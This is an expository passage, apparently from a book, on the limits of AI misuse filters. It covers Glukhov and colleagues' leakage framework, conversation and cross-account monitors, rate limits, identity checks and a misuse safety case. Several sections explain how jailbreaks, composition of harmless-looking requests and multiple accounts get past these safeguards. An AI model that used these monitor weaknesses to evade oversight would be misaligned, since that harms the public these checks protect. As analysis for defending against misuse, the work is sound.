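David Glukhov, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and four colleagues had already argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that better classifiers can't fully solve the problem. They distinguish semantic censorship, which judges what a text means, from syntactic censorship, which looks only at its form. Filters for harmful content are mostly meant to judge meaning.

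One of their arguments is that judging meaning can be undecidable, which means that no procedure gets every case right. Computer programs are the standard example. Suppose a filter could always identify programs that would erase the user's files. Take a program P that erases nothing, and add a last line that erases the files. The new program erases them only if P finishes, so the filter could be used to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so the perfect filter can't exist.

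This result rules out a filter that is right about every possible program, but a company can still block whatever its filter can't clear and accept that this will include some harmless programs. Virus scanners have the same limit and are still useful. The proof shows that some errors are unavoidable, but not how common they will be among the requests people actually make.

Glukhov and his colleagues add that models can follow instructions about how to write their answers, so a filter may not recognise the same meaning in every form. Finally, they argue that even if a filter judges each output correctly, users can combine permitted outputs into a forbidden one. They conclude that companies should treat filtering as a computer security problem and borrow that field's methods for controlling risk, instead of expecting better language models to solve it.

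### How much many answers reveal together

A year later, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) turned the argument about combined outputs into a mathematical framework that separates two kinds of adversary. A security adversary tries to make the model produce an output from a forbidden set, and either succeeds or fails. Jailbreaks belong here, even those that escalate gradually over several turns, because they still end in an output that a filter could catch. An inferential adversary tries to learn the answer to a forbidden question, using any outputs that help.

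Success for an inferential adversary is a matter of degree. Let p₀ be the probability that the adversary gives to the forbidden answer beforehand, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

p₁ · ln(p₁ / p₀).

If several answers are forbidden, the leakage is the sum over all of them. Suppose one adversary's confidence in the right answer rises from 10% to 90%, and another's from 0.1% to 0.9%. Both have become nine times as confident, but the second still knows almost nothing. Multiplying by the final confidence, p₁, accounts for this difference and gives a leakage of 1.98 for the first adversary and 0.02 for the second. Growing confidence in a harmless answer doesn't count, because the company has no reason to prevent it.

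The measure starts from what the adversary already believes, so repeating something the adversary knows for certain leaks nothing. This is close to the Census Bureau's standard, which counts only what a person's own record adds to what an observer could have inferred without it.

Glukhov and colleagues then set a limit, which they also call ε. A safeguard meets the limit for k questions if the expected leakage is at most ε, whichever k questions the adversary asks, for every adversary in a chosen collection. Testing this directly would mean checking every possible set of k questions, which defeats a company for the same reason that it defeats a query auditor. They therefore limit each answer on its own and prove that the expected leakage from k answers is at most

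kε + the dependence between the answers.

If ε = 0.01, one answer can take an adversary from 10% to just under 11%. If the dependence is zero, 100 such answers can leak up to 1 in total, enough to go from 10% to about 57%. The sum kε resembles the bound in the basic composition theorem of differential privacy.

The result is much weaker than that theorem because the answers depend on each other. In the survey, suppose the manager thinks each of the 12 staff is equally likely to stay or leave. Suppose also that she shouldn't learn the newcomer's plan, whichever it is.

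| What the manager sees | Expected leakage about the newcomer |
|---|---|
| Total for the 11 others | 0 |
| Total for all 12 | 0.04 |
| Both totals | 0.69 |

She could learn at most 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A limit of ε = 0.05 for each answer would allow both totals, and kε would then be only 0.1, so almost all the leakage comes from dependence between the answers. Glukhov and colleagues point out that this dependence disappears if the answers are independent of each other, or fully determined, once the true answer to the forbidden question is fixed. In the survey they are neither, because both totals also depend on how the other 11 staff answered.

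Differential privacy has no such extra term because its limit already covers an observer who knows everybody else's data. Glukhov and colleagues' limit covers only the adversaries in the chosen collection. If the survey firm included a manager who knew the other 11 answers, the total for all 12 would leak 0.69 to her by itself, and the firm would have to withhold or alter it. If a chatbot company included an adversary who already had all but one part of some harmful project, it would have to treat every part as dangerous, including the many that people want for ordinary reasons, because any part might be the missing one.

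### The cost in usefulness

To show that a safeguard can meet the limit, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a technique that survey researchers use to protect people who answer sensitive questions. The system gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as a blank. If the most that any one answer could leak is L, then

t = ε / L,

or 1 if ε is larger than L. With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the system answers one question in 100 and leaves the rest blank. Blanks are no use to anyone, so the system is 1% as useful as it would be without the safeguard. It treats harmless questions in the same way as dangerous ones, because L is the worst case over all questions.

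This safeguard is also vulnerable to repetition. Someone who asks the same question 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the full answer at least once. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits only the average leakage and so allows an expected total of 1 over 100 questions. A small ε may mean that every answer reveals a little, or that one answer in 100 reveals everything.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under any safeguard of this type, an answer can teach an honest user much more than ε only if what the user wants to know has little to do with what the adversary wants to know, or if the answer makes the adversary more confident in harmless conclusions. The limit therefore barely affects someone asking about holiday plans, but it may greatly restrict what a toxicology student can learn. Anthropic's filters follow the same pattern, since they still block toxicology even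 after the company removed most of its biology blocks.

A company couldn't yet set its filters with this mathematics. One person can change a count by at most 1, so a statistical agency knows how much noise to add, but a page of advice has no equivalent number. The company would need a list of forbidden questions, the possible answers to each, and a realistic idea of what its adversaries already believe. Glukhov and colleagues could measure leakage in their experiments because they used multiple-choice questions, which come with a list of possible answers. Anthropic reports recall and false positives, which are much easier to measure but are properties of single exchanges.

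They go further in their conclusion, writing that "robustness provides a false sense of safety", though they accept that direct attacks were easy in 2024, when they wrote, and expect them to become harder as defences improve. The quoted claim undersells robust filters, which are the main defence against repetition. A user who can get a forbidden answer directly has no reason to assemble it from parts. If Anthropic is right that its filters are now extremely hard to jailbreak, people who want to misuse its models have more reason to rely on composition than they did in 2024.

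The formula kε plus dependence also assumes that the safeguard can't see the user's other conversations, so the company has to treat every answer as though it might be the last piece someone needs. If the safeguard could see those conversations, and the company could tell which ones came from the same person, the company could answer freely at first and tighten the limit for users who had already learned a lot about one dangerous subject.

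## AI safeguards that track many requests

Chatbot companies already look beyond single exchanges. They watch whole conversations, review accounts afterwards, cap how much each account can use, and ask some users to prove who they are. Researchers have also proposed monitors that keep a tally for each account or link accounts.

| Defence | What it counts | Period | Who acts | Nearest case in statistics |
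|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation monitor | Signs of misuse in one conversation | The conversation | Software, at once | Auditing one user's questions |
| Account tally | Parts of a harmful project that one account has obtained | As long as the records last | Software flags the account | Privacy budget |
| Cross-account monitor | Similar suspicious requests from any account | Recent traffic | Software, at once | Auditing everyone's questions together |
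| Later review | An account's past activity | Weeks or months | Investigators | Checking usage logs |
| Rate limit | Number of requests | Hours to weeks | Software | Cap on queries |
| Identity checks and tiers | Who the user is, and for what purpose | At approval | The company's reviewers | Secure research centre |

### Conversations and accounts

A monitor that reads a whole conversation can detect a harmful project spread across requests that look harmless one by one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests this with 582 harmful goals, each split into 3 to 13 requests, and marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable. An alarm after that point is too late. The test also includes 583 ordinary tasks with a similar number of steps, so a monitor can't do well by flagging every long conversation.

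*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that follows long coding sessions. The researchers replayed attacks that an automated red-teaming agent (a program that looks for weaknesses) had used to get past a system's existing safeguards. The attacks covered 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. Without the probe, at least one successful attack went unflagged for 77 of those behaviours, and adding the probe reduced that number to 16. That is a big improvement, but one unflagged attack is enough for an attacker who wants one of the remaining 16.

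Conversation monitors start over with each new conversation. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes keeping a record for each user ID. Experts first list the components that each kind of harmful project needs. After each session, software identifies which of these components the model supplied, whatever reason the user gave, and adds any new ones to the user's record. The system flags the user when the record contains a set share of a project's components. If a project needs eight components and the share is half, the fourth triggers the flag.

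This is the closest AI equivalent of a privacy budget, because both keep a running total that never goes down. Each new release uses up some of the privacy budget even if it reveals almost nothing, but a component counts only once, however often the user asks for it. Harmless and repeated requests therefore can't hide the components in a user's record. Isak and Dressman also tried a method that carries forward a summary of earlier sessions, and it got worse at spotting misuse when such requests filled the history.

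A permanent record will also flag some honest people. Isak and Dressman's list of components includes forms that collect passwords and code that sends email, and anyone who builds online shops needs something similar. After a few years, an honest web developer could have several parts of a phishing kit on record. A flag is therefore a poor reason to ban an account, though it is a good reason to review one.

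Counting may also miss the most dangerous users. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each a risk score from 0 to 100, based on its activity across Anthropic's products. The number of attack techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). One espionage group scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had an AI agent link the steps and carry out most of them. Because the study covered only banned accounts, it can't show how well a count would separate attackers from ordinary users.

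### Misuse spread over several accounts

Isak and Dressman assume that each person uses one account. A query auditor can't assume this and has to treat all users as one person. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach for AI agents. Its monitor gives each new request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any account, much as Clio sorts conversations into topics, but as requests arrive. When a group collects enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model checks them together for signs that they belong to one harmful project. About 99% of traffic takes barely any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

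Brown and colleagues hid simulated attacks among harmless conversations and set both monitors to refuse the same share of the harmless ones, about 1.5%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and the ordinary monitor 55%. The advantage narrows as the harmless traffic grows, and on a real service harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in 100. A refusal rate of 1.5% would also be hard for a company to accept, because with a million harmless conversations a day it would wrongly interrupt about 15,000. The researchers counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, but a single refusal might not be enough to stop an attack.

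Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor, with full access to its scores. Unexpectedly, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to try variations of the same prompt from different accounts. Linking accounts therefore helps against repetition as well as composition. Brown and colleagues still conclude that their approach "helps to catch but does not solve" misuse spread over many accounts. An auditor of exact totals can calculate whether the answers together expose someone, while this monitor can only estimate from similar wording and content whether requests belong together.

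### Later review

Investigators can look for patterns that the automatic checks missed, as long as the company still has the conversations. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, and longer in some cases. It does this partly to catch abuse spread over several requests, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. This reduces privacy because the company must keep the kind of records that it built Clio to avoid reading.

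Next, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who is behind the account. The company then bans the accounts involved and uses what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and others that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such a report shows that review finds serious cases, but not what share of them, because nobody knows how many it missed.

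### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make in a given period. It mostly delays someone who keeps trying. In the last chapter's example, 1,000 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, gave a 63% chance of at least one success. A cap of 100 attempts a week would spread those attempts over ten weeks.

A cap on requests does much less against composition. Half of the harmful goals in the misuse benchmark needed seven requests or fewer, and a chatbot that allowed only six would be of little use. A cap on queries gave Diffix only partial protection for the same reason. Guru and colleagues also found that the highest-risk accounts often had an ordinary amount of activity.

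Companies may also set caps for reasons other than safety. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on the model for the first week after its return, and would then have to buy usage credits. A limit that users can pay to exceed does more to control the company's costs than to control misuse.

### Identity checks and tiers

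Honest and dishonest users sometimes send the same request, and only their identity and purpose would distinguish them. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade the immune system. Some scientists do such work legitimately, and a filter that processes only the text can't check who the applicants are. For similar reasons, Anthropic said in mid-2026 that Fable 5 would block work such as authorised break-in tests until the company had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

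OpenAI runs a programme of this kind for cybersecurity, now called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) gives its principle as "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards." OpenAI says it considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Individuals must pass a government ID check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September 2026 they have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device, and that accounts without one return to ordinary access.

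Secure research centres also check people and projects, two of the Five Safes. But researchers there work where staff can prevent misuse, and someone reviews their results before they leave, whereas an approved chatbot user works on their own computer and gets the answer immediately. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies add other oversight when they relax a model's restrictions for vetted researchers. This would replace some of the missing protection.

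Identity checks also fail if somebody else uses the account. Anthropic's threat report describes criminals who stole API keys, the codes that let a company's software use an AI model, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A tally of each account's requests would have attributed this activity to the company that owned the key. Most users have also never been through strict checks. When the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, Anthropic couldn't reliably verify anyone's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody.

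### Where the comparison with a privacy budget fails

A privacy budget counts every release about the person it protects, whoever asks, whereas an account tally counts only what one user has received. Suppose two people are working on the same harmful project and each has obtained a different three of its eight components. If the company flags users at four, it will flag neither, although together they have six. The problem is worse when people can also use other companies' chatbots. When two hospitals use differential privacy, their privacy losses add up to a known limit even if neither hospital knows about the other. Nobody can calculate a similar total for two chatbot companies, because neither knows which components the other has supplied.

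A statistical agency can also protect people by making its answers slightly wrong. A count of people in a town is still useful if it is off by three, but random errors could break a computer program or make medical advice harmful. An AI company can give less detail, or pass the request to a weaker model as Anthropic does, but it has no equivalent of adding a little noise and knowing exactly how much protection that provides.

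Differential privacy sets the same limit whatever a reader already knows, but the harm from a chatbot's answer depends on whether the user could have got the same information elsewhere. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks takes this into account. Its example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

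Anthropic used this reasoning about the jailbreak that led to the June 2026 export controls, saying the technique revealed only software flaws that weaker models, such as GPT-5.5, could also find. This is a fair reason to rate that jailbreak as minor, but a weaker reason to ignore an answer's place in a larger project, since public information may supply all the parts but one. Similarly, the draft scale lets assessors raise a jailbreak's rating if it combines with other known jailbreaks to create a greater risk.

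AI companies usually have more time to prevent harm than statistical agencies do. An agency can't recall a published table, and once a reader has subtracted one total from another, the private information is exposed. A chatbot company can't recall its answers either, but people usually need time to turn advice into harm, and the company may be able to ban or report them first. It can also fix the weakness for other users. Within three weeks of the export controls, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique. These measures help less when harm follows quickly, and an automated cyberattack may take only hours.

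### What a checkable claim has to state

A survey firm that uses differential privacy can claim, for example, "Over all our reports this year, no reader's odds about any one person's answers will change by more than a factor of 2.7, except with a probability of one in 100,000, whatever the reader already knows." The firm has then specified what is protected, against whom, with what outside knowledge, over how many releases and with what chance of failure. A mathematician can check the claim against the firm's method. The rule "We never report on groups smaller than ten" is easier to check but leaves all of these terms unspecified.

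The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published guidance that asks companies for part of this. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, ideally naming the people they must stop and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that limit access and those that keep the others effective over time.
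3. Collect evidence that they work, with outside experts gathering or assessing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and share the reasoning with others for criticism.

The first step turns a rule for users, such as "you may not use the model for cyberattacks", into a requirement on the company to prevent such use. AISI's summary doesn't require companies to state a number of requests or a failure rate, so a company could follow all five steps and still make a claim that is hard to test.

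The same model can also need several claims about its safeguards. The GovAI report recommends judging safeguards separately for each way a company offers a model. For example, a claim about Fable's filters would be false for Mythos, which has fewer filters.

### A published safety case

Engineers in other fields often present such a claim as a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which begins "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The simplest safety case for an AI model is that the model can't do the dangerous thing. If it can, the company has to argue that its safeguards are good enough.

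Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, wrote an argument of the second type for an imaginary company in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). Their main claim is that the AI assistant, with its safeguards, adds less than a set amount T to the expected harm from one kind of large-scale misuse. The safeguards are refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and daily updates to fix jailbreaks.

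The company first hires a red team, a group of skilled people who try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how much time they spend per answered request. It doesn't ban the red team's accounts, because that would interrupt the work. Instead, it adds time for each ban they would have received, based on a separate test of how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If they would have been banned five times and a new account takes four days, the company adds 20 days.

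The next step is to work out what the delay does to the risk. Let p(t) be the chance that someone succeeds after working for time t with an assistant that has no safeguards. Suppose they use Q answers a day, so that r answers take r/Q days, and let E(r) be the extra time needed to get r answers past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that

p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p(r/Q).

In other words, the safeguards don't change how useful the answers are, only how long it takes to get them. The expected harm per year is then

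a · D · ∫ p_safe(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long people keep trying before they give up. The company subtracts the harm that would happen if the assistant didn't exist, and compares the result with T.

Suppose a project takes 60 answers, people use three a day, and the red team needs 60 days to get the answers past the safeguards. The safeguards then lengthen the project from 20 days to 80. Suppose also that 100 people a year attempt it, and that 40 of them would persist for 20 days but only four for 80. Only those who finish can succeed, and one in 1,000 of them does. The company should then expect one success every 25 years without safeguards and one every 250 years with them. If T corresponds to one success a century, the assistant passes only with the safeguards.

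If ten people rather than four would persist for 80 days, the expected rate would be one success a century, exactly at the limit. The number who would persist comes from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

The company also keeps testing after release and promises to fix a growing risk within a month. To see whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly appears and defeats every safeguard. In their example the risk took three months to exceed T, which leaves time to respond. They say the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, or that happen too fast for the company to react.

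| What a claim should state | What this safety case states |
|---|---|
| What is protected | Society, from one kind of large-scale harm |
| Against whom | People with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 |
| Outside knowledge | Whatever those people could achieve without the assistant |
| Number of requests | No fixed limit, but an estimate of the time needed for any number |
| Chance of failure | Included in the expected harm, which must stay below T |

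This is much closer to a checkable claim than a classifier's error rate is. But it doesn't cover state-backed groups or professional criminals, so the company has to show separately that the assistant adds little to what they can already do. The last row is also weaker than it looks, because T limits expected harm only if the estimates are right, and the case gives no probability that they are wrong.

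The case only partly covers composition. The red team may send the assistant any request, so its members could try to build a forbidden answer from harmless-looking parts. But the company grades each response, and a grader who doesn't look at the parts together may give little credit. The case also has no rate limit. It assumes that inexperienced people gain nothing from answers beyond a fixed number a day. A cap on requests would enforce that assumption, at least for people with one account.

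### Imperfect layers and stated limits

Supporters of layered safeguards argue that no single barrier has to be perfect. Anthropic says that making a model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and relies on several defences that together make misuse slow and difficult. The safety case shows that delay is valuable even if every determined attacker could eventually get through, because most people give up. Extra attempts also give a company more chances to notice them. The probe that cut the open behaviours from 77 to 16 was worth adding, although it offers no guarantee.

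Critics can answer that layered safeguards are easy to overrate. If three barriers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three miss the same requests, one in ten gets through. Clio's layers shared a weakness of this kind, since none was built to remove a diagnosis. The GovAI report adds that current evaluations mostly test the safeguards built around the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. Those are the defences that can track requests across conversations, so companies have the least evidence about the safeguards needed to deal with composition.

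According to Johnson, Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators also need a specific claim to test. For example, a company could say that a skilled red team needs at least 60 days to get 60 particular answers past its safeguards. If a team then did it in ten days, the claim would be wrong, and the company would know which number to correct in its risk estimate. No such result could disprove Anthropic's statement that its combined safeguards make Fable 5 "very difficult to misuse".
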